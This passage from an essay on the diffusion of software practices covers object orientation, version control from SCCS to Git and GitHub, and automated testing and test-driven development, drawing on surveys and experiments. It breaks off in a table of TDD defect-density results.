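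Adoption was low when Fichman and Kemerer wrote. Low and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate by the consultant Edward Yourdon that about 3 per cent of commercial software development organisations in the United States had adopted object orientation. *An Exploration of the Diffusion of Object-Oriented Systems Development* (Johnson and Satzinger, 2000) cites a 1996 estimate that 17 per cent of organisations were actively using it. The two estimates may not cover the same kind of organisation, so they give only a rough idea of growth, but the second is within the range where Rogers placed the take-off. Technical organisations seem to have adopted it earlier. According to Pfleeger, when Marvin Zelkowitz asked people in 1995 which technologies had most affected their work, 21 of the 44 respondents named object-oriented technology, including all 12 at NASA.

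The trade paper *Computerworld* had forecast 80 per cent usage by 2001. I found no comparable count for that year to check the forecast against, but informed observers thought the change had happened. In *Crossing the Object-Data Divide*, Ambler (2000) called object-oriented and component-based technologies the norm in software development. Two years later, Deligiannis and colleagues thought objects could be considered dominant, "certainly for non-legacy systems". That qualification matters for the forecast because large in-house departments had many old systems to maintain. Fichman and Kemerer were therefore right about the first few years. They had also said the technology would have to evolve, and Java, released two years after their paper, was a large part of that evolution.

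Pfleeger notes that Yourdon reported declining interest in object orientation in 1998. If Ambler was right, programmers were still using objects but no longer considered them news.

### Which organisations moved first

The sociologist Paul Attewell had argued that firms put off adopting a complex technology until the knowledge barrier falls. To explain why some firms adopt one earlier, Fichman and Kemerer (1997) proposed in *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* that learning costs these firms less, for three reasons. A firm that does a lot of development can spread the cost of learning over more projects. A firm whose staff already have related knowledge has less to learn. A firm with a wide variety of technical knowledge and activities is more likely to have some experience that helps with the new technology.

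They tested this with a survey of 608 information technology organisations in the United States, distributed on computer disks. Their measure of assimilation ran from first awareness of object-oriented languages to general deployment, which guarded against the assimilation gap. Kemerer also discussed this gap in a talk summarised in the McIntire School of Commerce's *Managing Emerging Technologies* (1996). All three factors helped explain how far organisations had got.

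The survey found that large-scale development favoured assimilation, while the same researchers had expected large departments to be slow. Both can be right, because the forecast was about how quickly large departments would adopt objects as a group, and the survey compared organisations with one another. Large departments could be slow overall and still be ahead of small ones. The survey was less able to separate causes from effects, because a firm that experiments with objects becomes more knowledgeable and more diverse by doing so.

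Later studies support the emphasis on learning. In *Critical Factors for Assimilation of Object-Oriented Programming Languages*, Cho and Kim (2001) studied 220 organisations and found that intensive training helped assimilation. They also found that assimilation was hindered by satisfaction with existing technology, which makes the relative advantage of a new technology look small.

Johnson and Satzinger instead surveyed individual programmers, posting 1,500 questionnaires and analysing 150 replies. A programmer's receptiveness to object orientation was by far the best predictor of adoption, followed by perceived benefits such as easier programming. Co-workers and managers had a small effect. But they measured receptiveness partly with a question about the drive to use object-oriented development, and adoption by asking about the intention to use it. These are nearly the same question, so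 the strong association does little to explain why people changed. They also drew part of their sample from people who had registered for object-oriented conferences or subscribed to a newsletter on the subject.

### How the barrier came down

Some advocates of object orientation regarded it as a radical change that made older methods obsolete, while others thought a department could add it to its existing methods. Low and colleagues report that several authors found the gradual approach more productive and more widely accepted.

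C programmers could adopt C++ gradually because it could compile most existing C code. They could begin by using C++ as a stricter C, then write one class, and leave inheritance until later. In Rogers's terms, C++ was compatible with what these programmers knew and easy to try on a small scale. The disadvantage was that a programmer could stop after the first step and write procedural code in C++ for years.

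Graphical interfaces gave programmers a reason to make more use of objects. A window or a button has data, such as its position and label, and operations, such as drawing itself. A library can supply a Button class with both, so the programmer writes only the code that runs when the button is clicked. Pfleeger treats the ease of building graphical interfaces this way as evidence that objects help reuse, though she also cites research showing that reuse can succeed without them.

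Java came with a large standard library of classes for text, lists, files and network connections, so newcomers could use objects on their first day, long before they had to design one. Low and colleagues report that advocates of reuse had wanted firms to appoint an "objects librarian" to index and promote their own reusable code, a job similar to that of the librarian in IBM's programming teams. Java's standard library gave every Java programmer a shared collection without anyone having to appoint a librarian.

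Design was harder to learn from a library. In *Design Patterns* (1994), Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides named and described 23 recurring solutions. In the Observer pattern, for example, an object keeps a list of other objects and sends each a message when its own data change. Colleagues who had all learned the names could discuss a design briefly. Lutz Prechelt and colleagues tested the patterns on 29 professional programmers, who changed small programs before and after a course on patterns. Before the course, those unfamiliar with Observer took longer to change a program that used it than a simpler equivalent. In another program, the Decorator pattern made it quicker to add a feature but slower to work out behaviour that was now spread over several classes.

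### The switch in schools and universities

In the United States, the Advanced Placement (AP) exam in computer science lets secondary-school students earn university credit, so the language it uses affects what many schools teach. According to Grinnell College's *Historical use of case studies in AP CS* (2013), the exam used Pascal from 1984 to 1998, C++ from 1999 to 2003, and Java from 2004. The first C++ exams reused a large-integer program that students had previously studied in Pascal, now rewritten in C++, and the first Java exams reused a fish simulation from the C++ years in an object-oriented version.

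Teachers debated the move to C++ extensively. According to Grinnell College's *SIGCSE Interactions*, the officers of the main society for computer science educators wrote to the College Board, which runs the exam, about how it had made the decision. The C++ course was only "object-based", because it left out inheritance. The College Board's Ad Hoc Committee then recommended a fully object-oriented course in Java from 2003–04. eWeek's *C++ Falls Short of An A* complained that the exam should have gone straight to Java.

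The committee based its recommendation partly on surveys in 1999 and 2000 that asked university departments which languages they expected to use. The exam thus followed the universities, and its first Java students were still at school when Ambler was calling objects the norm. The switch therefore cannot explain the growth of object orientation in the 1990s, though it could start the next generation of programmers on objects.

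There is little evidence that this helped the beginners themselves. In the most relevant experiment in the review by Deligiannis and colleagues, Susan Wiedenbeck's group gave 86 students with little programming experience a program that simulates a population of cells, in either Pascal or C++. The students studied it for 15 minutes and answered 16 questions from memory, then answered them again with the program in front of them. Those who read Pascal scored significantly higher overall.

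The experimenters suggested that novices found it harder to picture the whole program because control was spread over several classes. But the C++ version was 188 lines long and the Pascal version 140, and Pascal, unlike C++, was designed for teaching. The experiment also tested reading over a short period, and did not follow students who learned objects first to see how well they programmed a year or two later, which is what a department choosing its first language would most want to know.

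### Productivity and quality

Deligiannis and colleagues found 18 controlled experiments on object-oriented technology, most of them with students and small programs. Two early experiments had results in favour of object orientation. Henry and Humphrey had 20 students make the same changes to two equivalent programs of about 4,000 lines, one in C and one in Objective-C, which adds objects to C. The changes to the Objective-C version affected fewer modules and lines. Lewis and colleagues had 21 senior students write a system in C++ or Pascal and allowed only some of them to reuse prepared components. The C++ programmers were more productive than the Pascal programmers when they could reuse code, but not when they had to write everything themselves.

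In this second result, the benefit is linked to reuse, which a firm does not get automatically. Low and colleagues stress that developers must design for both current and future uses, and that managers who measure productivity in lines of code discourage developers from using other people's code.

Briand and colleagues got less favourable results when they gave 13 students good and bad designs in both object-oriented and structured styles. They found no strong evidence that the good object-oriented designs were easier to maintain than the good structured ones, and poor design did more damage in the object-oriented versions. With only 13 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, if object-oriented code is more sensitive to bad design, inexperienced adopters are the most likely to be disappointed.

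Inheritance received the most attention. Daly and colleagues compared programs that used it with "flat" versions that did not, and three other teams repeated the experiment with variations.

| Experimenters | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daly and colleagues (1996) | 31 students and recent graduates | Three levels of inheritance helped, but performance deteriorated with five |
| Cartwright (1998) | 10 students | With three levels, changes were shorter but took longer to make |
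| Unger and Prechelt (1998) | 115 students | Deeper inheritance brought no general gain in speed or quality |
| Harrison and colleagues (2000) | 48 students | Flat versions were easier to modify than those with three or five levels |

The four experiments gave conflicting results on moderate inheritance, but none showed a benefit from five levels. Deligiannis and colleagues object that several of the programs used inheritance badly. In one, "Director" was a subclass of "Technician". They also point out that the experimenters made the flat versions by copying code from parent classes into their subclasses, which nobody avoiding inheritance would have done.

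### The retreat from inheritance

Working programmers reached a similar conclusion from experience. Suppose the theatre offers separate discounts for students, members and matinees. If every combination needs its own class, three discounts produce eight classes, and a fourth would double the number. The alternative is composition, in which one object contains others:

```
class Ticket
    data: base, discounts
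    method price()
        p = base
        for each d in discounts
            p = d.apply(p)
        return p
```

One Ticket class now covers all eight cases, and when a customer stops being a student, the program removes one discount from the list. With inheritance, the program would usually have to replace the whole ticket, because in most languages an object cannot change its class. Composition also reduces the risk of the fragile base class problem, in which a change to a parent class breaks its subclasses. In 2002, Deligiannis and colleagues wrote that most authors preferred composition to inheritance.

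Programmers also kept their old relational databases. These store data in tables and identify each record by a key, while a program identifies an object by its place in memory. *Crossing the Object-Data Divide* (Dr. Dobb's, 2000) describes this mismatch as a fact of life for business programmers. Firms mostly wrote code to translate between tables and objects rather than move their data into a new kind of database. Complete object-oriented development processes, which prescribe how to analyse and design a whole system, also had limited success. *Planning and Managing the Human Factors for the Adoption and Diffusion* reports that many organisations had not implemented any.

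Two later languages made composition the default. Go, which Google announced in 2009, has no classes or inheritance. Programmers attach methods to a type of data and define interfaces, which are lists of methods. Any type with the methods on the list fits the interface, so a theatre's software could add up the prices of tickets, programmes and drinks without giving them a common parent. Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, has similar lists called traits. A trait can supply a ready-made method, but one data type cannot inherit the contents of another. Programmers in both languages still keep data and operations together and call t.price() without testing the type of t, but they cannot build the deep class hierarchies that many textbooks of the 1990s taught.

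## Version control

Version control changes how programmers save their code and combine it with their colleagues' code, whereas structured programming and object orientation changed the code itself. Without version control, a programmer keeps old copies in folders with names like "backup2", and two people who edit the same file can easily erase each other's work.

### Two people and one price list

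A programmer takes a working copy of the project's files from the repository, changes it, and records the result as a new version with a note on the reason for the change. Systems differ mainly in how they handle two people wanting to change the same file at the same time.

Suppose a theatre keeps its ticket prices in a four-line file, now at version 7. Ana wants to raise the adult price from 20 to 22, and Ben wants to cut the matinee price from 15 to 14.

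A locking system locks the file when Ana checks it out. Ben can read the file but cannot save a change until Ana checks it back in as version 8. He then checks out version 8 and turns it into version 9. Nobody's work disappears, but if Ana goes on holiday without checking the file in, Ben has to wait or ask an administrator to break the lock.

Under a central merging system, both of them copy version 7 and start work at once. Ana finishes first and commits her file to the central server as version 8. The server refuses Ben's commit, because he started from version 7, so he asks for an update. The program then does a three-way merge, comparing both files with the version they started from:

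| Line | Version 7 | Ana | Ben | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Student | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Child | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Matinee | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

No line has two competing changes, so the program keeps both edits, and Ben commits the result as version 9. If he had also changed the adult price to 21, the program would have reported a conflict and left the choice to him. The program compares only text, so a merge without conflicts can still break the code. For example, Ana might rename a procedure while Ben adds a call to it under the old name.

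Under a distributed system, Ana and Ben each have the whole repository on their own computers. Ana can commit two changes on a train with no connection, and Ben can commit one at home. The history then splits and comes together again:

```
7 --- A1 --- A2 --- M
  \                /
   B1 ------------
```

Ana pushes her two versions to a shared repository. Ben pulls them, merges them with his own to make M, and pushes M. He could also have fetched Ana's versions directly from her computer, since the system itself does not treat any copy as the main one.

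The two lines of work in the diagram are branches. Programmers also create branches on purpose, for example to try out a new seating plan, and later merge or abandon them.

### From SCCS to Git

Development of the Source Code Control System (SCCS) began at Bell Laboratories in late 1972. Rochkind (1975), in *The Source Code Control System*, described the problems it was meant to solve. Near-identical copies of a program filled the disk, and a fix to one copy often never reached the others. It was hard to tell what had changed and when, or which version a customer had.

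SCCS stored each change as a delta, a set of inserted and deleted lines. To rebuild a version, it read a single file and kept or skipped each line according to the deltas that belonged to that version. For its largest user on IBM machines, a project with about 100 programmers, the full history took only 37 per cent more space than the latest versions alone. SCCS also required programmers to give a reason for every change, though Rochkind regretted that some wrote only "Another bug" or "Tried again".

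| System | Date | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| SCCS | Begun 1972, published 1975 | Keeping every version without a full copy of each |
| RCS | 1982 | Retrieving the newest version quickly, by storing it whole and working backwards to older ones |
| CVS | 1986 | Letting several people edit the same file at once |
| Subversion | 2000 | Recording a change to several files as a single unit, which CVS did not do |
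| BitKeeper | About 2000 | Giving every developer a complete repository |
| Git | 2005 | Doing the same with free software that was fast enough for Linux |

SCCS and RCS used locks. Dick Grune of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam gave up locking because of his students' timetables. Grune recalls in *Concurrent Versions System CVS* that he was writing a compiler with two students, one who worked from nine to five and one who kept irregular hours, while he was free only in the evenings. He wrote scripts on top of RCS that let each of them commit independently, and posted the scripts publicly in June 1986.

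Merging caused little trouble in practice, though it sounds riskier than locking. Brian Berliner rewrote Grune's scripts as a full program at the computer company Prisma, where 14 developers shared more than 17,000 files. Berliner reported in *CVS II* that conflicts between colleagues were "quite rare" and usually easy to resolve. When a supplier sent a new release of the operating system that Prisma had modified, 94 files needed merging by hand, and one developer finished them in two days.

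The distributed systems owe much to the Linux kernel, which thousands of volunteers were writing under Linus Torvalds. According to FLOSS Manuals' *Multiplicity and Social Coding*, the project had no version control system until 2002, because Torvalds thought the centralised ones unsuitable. Changes reached him through a hierarchy of trusted delegates. When this arrangement came under strain, he chose BitKeeper, which was controversial because it was proprietary. In 2005 its owner withdrew the free licence, and Torvalds wrote Git as a replacement.

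### Was it rare before 1999?

The programmer Jeff Atwood, in Coding Horror's *Fifty Years of Software Development*, argued that version control was not widespread until 1999. Microsoft had offered SourceSafe, a locking system, since the mid-1990s, but in his view it reached the mainstream only when Microsoft bundled it with an edition of Visual Studio in 1998. CVS became popular through SourceForge, an open-source hosting site that he dates to 2000. Atwood gave no usage figures, so these dates show only when version control became easy to obtain.

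Version control took about 27 years to reach general use, counting from the start of work on SCCS. Atwood counted fifteen years from CVS and thought this matched Redwine and Riddle's model exactly. But work on version control began before CVS, and the period Redwine and Riddle measured ends before most people use a technology.

Large organisations had version control much earlier. According to Rochkind, almost all software projects at his site used a set of tools that included SCCS by 1975. About half of the large Los Angeles companies surveyed in 1977 had library software, though such packages did not necessarily keep a full history. The slides *Source Code Control System (NT 3.1)* show that Microsoft's Windows NT team managed six million lines of code with an in-house system in the early 1990s. Two-Bit History (2018) describes CVS as the most popular system for about a decade before Subversion,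 but that ranking covers only people who already used version control.

Other groups were late even by Atwood's standard. Linux's developers did not adopt version control until 2002. In surveys of research software engineers, who write programs for scientists, *Version control tools used for software development* found that 24 per cent of respondents used no version control in 2017 and 3 per cent in 2022. The claim about 1999 is therefore plausible for individuals and small teams but wrong for many large organisations.

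The long delay has several likely causes. Like tests, version control is partly a preventive innovation. A person working alone gets less from it than a team does. Locking systems made their users wait for one another, and early systems ran only on certain machines. Before free hosting, a team also had to run its own server. Rochkind thought a written specification would not "sell" such a departure from normal methods, so Bell Laboratories built a working prototype in under three months and let several projects try it for six months. Linux grew into a major operating system without any of these tools, so version control was less obviously necessary at the time than it seems now.

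### Leaving the central server

By 2009, software projects were moving to distributed systems. In *Why are software projects moving from centralized to decentralized version control systems?*, de Alwis and Sillito (2009) studied the reasons given in developers' notes and documentation from four open-source projects. A later study at Microsoft cites their work for three attractions of distributed systems: lightweight branches, operations that run on the programmer's own computer, and easier collaboration. Projects expected these benefits, which explains why they moved but does not show that moving helped them.

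More than half of the repositories listed in Ohloh, an open-source software directory later renamed Open Hub, still used centralised version control in December 2016. RedMonk's *Fear of Forking* (2016) puts the share at 54 per cent, down from 86 per cent in November 2010. RedMonk warns that the directory may not represent all repositories. The figures probably also understate the change among active programmers, because abandoned projects stay on the list with whatever system they last used. In 2010, one chief technology officer told RedMonk that with branches everywhere "we'd be stepping all over each other".

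*Transition from Centralized to Decentralized Version Control Systems* (Muşlu, Bird and colleagues, 2014), a study of Microsoft, gives the most detailed account of the switch to distributed version control inside a company. The researchers interviewed ten developers who had switched within the same project, sorted the answers into themes, and then sent a survey to 150 others, of whom 70 replied. Fifty-seven of the 70 had used a distributed system at Microsoft, sometimes through a bridge that copied their work to the company's central server.

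| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I prefer small, frequent commits to one large one | 97% |
| Central systems make it hard to switch between tasks | 76% |
| Distributed systems are hard to learn | 58% |
| They cope with my product's size by default | 39% |
| They cope with it after some initial setup | 62% |
| Their branches let me switch tasks efficiently | 98% |
| I write code faster since the change | 60% |
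| My code is more correct since the change | 33% |

Microsoft's procedures explain much of the enthusiasm. Code had to pass builds and tests before it entered the central repository, so developers could not use it to save half-finished work. The organisation usually decided whether to create a branch there, as 81 per cent confirmed. A distributed system let developers make private commits and branches without permission.

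Some of the difficulty came from what programmers already knew about central systems, where "commit" sends a change to everybody, whereas in a distributed system it saves the change only on the programmer's own machine. Distributed systems also copy the entire history to every computer by default, which took ten hours for one developer. Twelve people had gone back to a central system, mostly because the distributed one fitted badly with other company tools, could not handle the product's size, or was not what the rest of their team used. Muşlu and colleagues therefore advise whole teams to switch together rather than letting a few early adopters go first.

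The survey went to people on internal mailing lists about distributed version control, so it probably overstates the appeal of distributed systems. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents said the move to a distributed system would have been unnecessary if the old central one had offered offline operations and lightweight branches.

The gains in speed are also only developers' own impressions. To look for changes in behaviour, Brindescu, Codoban and colleagues analysed 358,300 commits and surveyed 820 people for *How Do Centralized and Distributed Version Control Systems Impact Software Changes?* (2014). Commits in distributed repositories were 32 per cent smaller than in centralized ones, and developers split their work into separate commits more often. This suggests that distributed tools encourage developers to save their work in small steps, although projects that chose Git early may already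 have been tidier.

### GitHub and the pull request

Mercurial, another free distributed system from 2005, was a close rival to Git. It was easier to learn for people who knew Subversion, so it should have done better on Rogers's attributes of compatibility and complexity. In Stack Overflow's *Beyond Git* (2023), Mercurial's core developers say it lost in the early 2010s largely because of GitHub and the Linux community's endorsement of Git.

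GitHub opened in 2008 as a website that hosts Git repositories, free for public projects. It made contributing to a stranger's project much easier. A newcomer presses a button to fork (copy) the repository, commits a change to a new branch in the copy, and opens a pull request for the owners to merge that branch into their repository. GitHub displays the changed lines, the owners comment on them, and the newcomer can push corrections to the same branch. If the owners are satisfied, they press another button to merge it. Many companies now use the same procedure among colleagues, as a written version of IBM's walk-through.

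GitHub also gives each user a public profile that lists their projects and contributions. This made work with Git highly observable, in Rogers's sense, and gave programmers who wanted to impress employers a reason to put their code there.

Each new user made GitHub more useful to the others. Contributors already had accounts, other tools connected to it, and answers to common problems were easy to find. Fichman and Kemerer had described such increasing returns to adoption. GitHub had more than 5.8 million active users by late 2016, according to RedMonk. A Google engineer who prefers Mercurial for his own projects told Stack Overflow that he would choose Git for a new company "to avoid having to retrain and argue with new hires". Stack Overflow itself first chose Mercurial, mainly because it had easy access to Mercurial hosting, but later gave in and switched to Git.

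GitHub was probably only part of the reason Git became more popular than Mercurial, though hosting determined which system many teams tried first. Patrick Thomson, a GitHub engineer who had compared the two systems in 2008, still considered Mercurial slow on large repositories, and the Google engineer also credited the many new features from Git's contributors.

### A distributed tool with a shared centre

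Torvalds designed Git for a project in which many people keep their own versions and pass changes up a hierarchy, but most of its adopters do not work that way. In *Cohesive and Isolated Development with Branches*, Barr, Rigby and colleagues (2012) studied more than sixty open-source projects that adopted distributed version control. The vast majority still shared code through one central repository, but they used branches much more than before. A branch let developers work together on a task with less interference from other people's changes.

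Teams kept a centre, either a shared repository or a leader, because it reduced the number of exchanges each member needed to stay up to date. In a team of 40 equals without a shared repository, one member may have to collect changes from 39 others. With a shared repository, one exchange is enough. In a hierarchy, a programmer needs changes only from the leader and a few direct subordinates.

Rigby, Barr and colleagues (2013), in *What Effect does Distributed Version Control have on OSS Project Organization?*, tested this reasoning on Linux, which used Git, and on FreeBSD, an operating system whose developers used a central repository and settled disputes by consensus and voting. For each pair of developers, they counted how often each had approved the other's changes, x and y, and calculated

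h = |x − y| / (x + y)

h is 1 if all the approvals between a pair go one way, and 0 if equal numbers go each way. In Linux, 94 per cent of pairs had an h of exactly 1, compared with 73 per cent in FreeBSD. Among pairs who had approved each other's work at least once, the median h was 0.96 in Linux and 0.75 in FreeBSD.

Two projects are too few to establish a general rule, and Linux had its hierarchy before it adopted Git. Rigby and colleagues doubt that a new version control system would change how a project governs itself. Their result helps explain why Git spread further than the practice it was built to support. A team of equals can use Git's branches every day without taking code directly from a colleague's computer.

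### Git today

Stack Overflow's 2022 survey found that 93 per cent of developers used Git. *The Pragmatic Engineer 2025 Survey* asked readers of Gergely Orosz's newsletter to name the tools they used. Of the 2,997 usable responses, 78 per cent mentioned some form of version control, almost always Git. Subversion had 18 mentions (0.6 per cent) and Mercurial six (0.2 per cent). The other 22 per cent may well use Git too, since people listing tools from memory can easily forget such an ordinary one. Some beginners are a clearer exception, since Stack Overflow's *Asked and answered* (2022) reports that 17 per cent of people learning to code used no version control.

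Locking survives in video game development because two artists cannot merge their changes to the same picture, so one has to wait. JetBrains' *The State of Game Development 2025* (2025) found that 45 per cent of respondents at the largest studios used Perforce, a central system with locks, and 25 per cent used Subversion. Among hobbyists, 79 per cent used GitHub. Few respondents worked at large studios, so the percentages for those studios are rough.

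Git remains hard to learn. It has a staging area, where programmers assemble a change before committing it, and commands that rewrite history and can destroy work if misused. Jujutsu, a newer system started by the Google engineer Martin von Zweigbergk, has no staging area, records the state of the files automatically and lets users undo almost any operation. It can store its history in an ordinary Git repository, so one programmer can try it while the rest of the team stays on Git. This avoids the problem that early adopters had at Microsoft. It also makes Jujutsu's users hard to count, because they may tell a survey that they use Git.

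Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input, have given branches another use. *A Retrospective on the Source Code Control System* (Farrow, 2025) quotes Rochkind wondering whether AI will need version control and, if so, whether it will use Git or something AI has invented. So far, agents mostly use Git. An agent typically works on its own branch and opens a pull request, which a person can read, correct or reject like a colleague's.

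Developers increasingly run several agents at once, and JetBrains (2026) describes its own product, still in preview, for combining them in one workflow. Two agents working in the same folder would overwrite each other's files. Git's worktree command, available since 2015, solves this by attaching several folders to one repository, each with a different branch. Many Microsoft developers had done something similar by hand, keeping several full copies of the code to switch between tasks. They had to rebuild the program in every copy, and agents in separate worktrees often have to do the same. The agents' changes must also still be merged later. If two agents edit the same line, somebody has to resolve the conflict, and if one renames a procedure that the other calls, the merge may succeed but leave a program that fails.

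## Automated testing and test-driven development

Version control records every change to a program, but not whether the program still works afterwards. Programmers used to check that by trying a few inputs by hand after each change. An automated test is a check written as code, so a computer can repeat it thousands of times a day. Many companies now run such tests on every change, but far fewer programmers write each test before the code it checks, as test-driven development (TDD) requires.

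### One booking fee, test first

Suppose the theatre adds a fee of 3 to every order under 50. A programmer using TDD starts with a test for a function that does not exist yet:

```
test "small orders pay the fee"
    check total(20) = 23
```

The test fails, because there is no function called total. The programmer then writes just enough code to make it pass:

```
function total(order)
    return order + 3
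```

Next comes a second test:

```
test "orders of 50 or more pay no fee"
    check total(50) = 50
```

This fails too, because the function returns 53. The programmer adds a condition, and both tests pass:

```
function total(order)
    if order >= 50
        return order
    return order + 3
```

The last step is refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. Here the programmer might replace the numbers 50 and 3 with descriptive names, then run both tests again. Advocates usually recommend about five minutes for a cycle and ten at most, according to *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016).

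A programmer working test-last would write the whole function and then the two tests. *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) describes test-last tests as a way to verify finished features, whereas in TDD each failing test prompts the next piece of code. Either way, the project ends up with the same function and the same tests. If a colleague later changes ">=" to ">" by mistake, the second test fails whether it was written before or after the function. The argument for writing the test first is that the programmer has to decide what the function should do before getting absorbed in how it does it, and cannot put off the test until there is no time left.

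### From SUnit to the build server

Kent Beck published SUnit, a small testing framework for Smalltalk, in 1994. Three years later he and Erich Gamma, who had co-written *Design Patterns*, wrote a version for Java called JUnit. Programmers copied the design in so many other languages that the family became known as xUnit. An xUnit framework finds the tests in a project, runs each one separately and lists the failures. JUnit's early graphical version also showed a bar that turned green if every test passed and red if any failed.

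JUnit did well on several of Rogers's attributes. It was free, so nobody needed a manager's approval to buy it. Tests were ordinary Java code, so programmers had no new notation to learn. A programmer could also write one test for an old program without changing anything else. The bar made the result easy to see and gave an immediate reward for a preventive practice. In *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture*, Mike Bland, a former Google engineer, writes that "immediate gratification is what really hooked most of us", rather than data or rational argument.

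TDD spread through the same circle of people. Developers had used forms of it for decades, according to *Test-Driven Development*, an article in *Computer* magazine, but it became widely known as part of Beck's agile method, Extreme Programming. So did continuous integration, in which programmers merge their work into a shared version at least daily and a server builds and tests the program each time. CruiseControl, a free server for this, appeared in 2001. From 2011, Travis CI offered the same service over the web, free to public projects on GitHub.

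On GitHub, test results appear beside each pull request, and the owners can block a merge until every test passes, so programmers don't have to remember to run the tests. A project can also reject code that arrives without tests. But the server that runs the tests receives finished changes, so it cannot make programmers write the tests before the code, as TDD requires. Automated testing could therefore become a default in a way that TDD could not.

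The available figures fit this difference. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) cites one study that found unit tests in 62 per cent of 20,000 open-source projects, and another in which 79 per cent of 344 engineers, testers and architects at Microsoft said they used them. A third study classified only 3.7 per cent of more than 250,000 GitHub repositories as using TDD. This figure is rough because repositories do not record the order of work between commits.

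### Google's volunteers

A free framework alone did not make testing spread, even at a company full of strong programmers. In its early years, Google relied mostly on clever people to get the software right. By 2005, the team behind the Google Web Server, which handles search queries, was struggling to release new versions. At one point, more than 80 per cent of its releases had to be withdrawn because of bugs that affected users, according to Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering.

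The team's technical lead decided that every change must include tests, and that a server would run them continuously. Bland recalls that the rule often frustrated engineers from other teams who wanted to launch features, but that the web server team would not make exceptions. Within a year, emergency releases fell by half, although the team was making more changes than ever.

Volunteers who called themselves the Testing Grouplet spread the idea to the rest of the company. A speaker biography of Bland on Meetup dates their effort to 2005–2010. Developers outnumbered testers ten to one, so the volunteers had to persuade developers to test their own code. Mediratta describes several of their attempts in *Testing on the Toilet*. Weekly beer parties were fun but reached too few people. Orientation classes for new engineers, talks by well-known speakers and yearly "Fixit" days worked better, and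 Google kept them.

Their best-known idea was to put one-page lessons on the walls of toilet cubicles. Each flyer explained a single technique, such as replacing a slow database with a simple stand-in during a test. Levesque, a Google engineer, reported flyers in almost 500 cubicles worldwide when the company made the series public. Trenk wrote in *The First Annual Testing on the Toilet Awards* (2015) that the series had begun in 2006 and still appeared weekly, with thousands of readers. By then it also covered security and clean code. Each lesson took about a minute to read and required no sign-up, so the flyers could reach engineers who would never have chosen a course on testing.

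Flyers made people aware of techniques, but a team with thousands of lines of untested code also needed to know where to start, so the volunteers created a five-level program called Test Certified. At the first level, a team set up a server to run its tests, began measuring how much of its code the tests covered, sorted the tests by size and identified the unreliable ones. Later levels had stricter conditions, such as not releasing software while a test was failing. An internal web page showed every team's level, which appealed to their competitiveness. More than 1,500 projects had taken part by 2015, when Google replaced the program with automatic measurements.

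Testing clearly became normal at Google, but it is harder to tell which part of the campaign was responsible. The web server team had no comparison group, and a team that changes its methods in its worst year will often improve anyway. The accounts also come mainly from people who ran or admired the campaign. Bland gives some of the credit to new recruits, who were more open to testing than the established staff. The web server team also succeeded by making tests compulsory, which the volunteers with flyers had no power to do. Its rule required each change to have a test but let programmers write the code first.

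### What the WatchDog recordings showed

The best evidence on how programmers test comes from WatchDog, a program that runs inside a code editor and records when its user reads, changes or runs code and tests. *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2015) first used it to follow 416 engineers for five months. A larger study by Beller and colleagues (2019) covered 2,443 engineers over two and a half years, with about 161 years of working time in four editors. Most participants wrote Java, and a separate recorder supplied data on 55 C# users.

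The researchers saw someone read, change or run a test in only 43 per cent of the projects. They concluded that about half of the developers did not actively test in the editor. Even in projects with tests that the editor could run, developers ran at least one in only 8 per cent of their sessions. In those sessions, they ran tests 15 times on average. The typical run took half a second. More than half of the runs failed, usually because of a single test.

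When registering a project, WatchDog users estimated how they divided their time between tests and other code. On average they expected to spend 49 per cent on tests, but the recordings showed 28 per cent. The slider started at 50 per cent, which may have influenced their answers, although they had to move it before continuing.

The team identified TDD by translating Beck's description into a pattern of recorded events. In the strict version, the developer changes a passing test, the test fails, the developer changes the program, and the test passes again. The lenient version allowed common departures, such as creating an empty class so that the test can run, or skipping a run whose result is obvious. Refactoring between cycles counted towards TDD in both versions.

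A few enthusiasts supplied most of the data, while many people used WatchDog only briefly and may have tested on other days. The team therefore repeated its analysis on 181 frequent users, using 88 randomly chosen sessions from each.

| Measure | All participants | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with any testing activity | 43% | 58% |
| Average share of time spent on tests | 28% | 26% |
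| Developers with any strict TDD | 1.7% | 6% |
| Developers with any lenient TDD | 5.6% | 22% |

The 22 per cent figure is much higher than 1.7 per cent, but it includes anyone who followed the cycle even occasionally. Across the whole study, only 16 people followed the lenient cycle in more than a fifth of their recorded work. Developers said they used TDD in 574 projects, and the recordings confirmed it in 47. Those who followed it tended to be experienced. Recruitment probably did not make TDD look much rarer than it was, because the researchers had advertised WatchDog to people interested in testing.

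One objection is that programmers also run tests outside the editor, by typing a command in a separate window or leaving the work to the integration server. Beller and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that developers of part of Eclipse submit untested changes because running the tests would make their machines unusable. But they argue that servers serve a different purpose. A build on Travis CI took about 20 minutes on average, too long for the quick feedback that TDD depends on, and tests caused only 4 per cent of Java builds there to fail, while 57 per cent of test runs in the editor failed. More generally, they assume that people divide their time between tests and other code in about the same way outside the editor as inside it.

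This answer is good for servers but weaker for tests run in the separate command window, which can finish in seconds. Someone who worked that way might follow TDD faithfully without the recorder detecting it, so the TDD figures are probably somewhat too low. The objection affects the other results less, because the researchers counted a project as having testing activity if anyone even opened a test in the editor, and they measured time spent reading and writing tests, not running them.

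### Small steps or the right order?

If TDD had a large and obvious benefit, its rarity would be surprising. The most favourable evidence comes from four teams at Microsoft and IBM, which Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft and three colleagues studied in 2008. (He is not the Nagappan who counted "go to" statements in C.) Each team used TDD, and the researchers compared it with a team that did not. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) explains that both teams in a pair worked on the same product with the same technology, under the same senior manager. The blog post *study on benefits of tdd* lists the results for defect density, the number of faults for a given amount of code:

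| Team using TDD | Defect density relative to its comparison team |
|---|---|
| IBM, device drivers | 61% |
| Microsoft, Windows | 38% |
| Microsoft, MSN | 24% |
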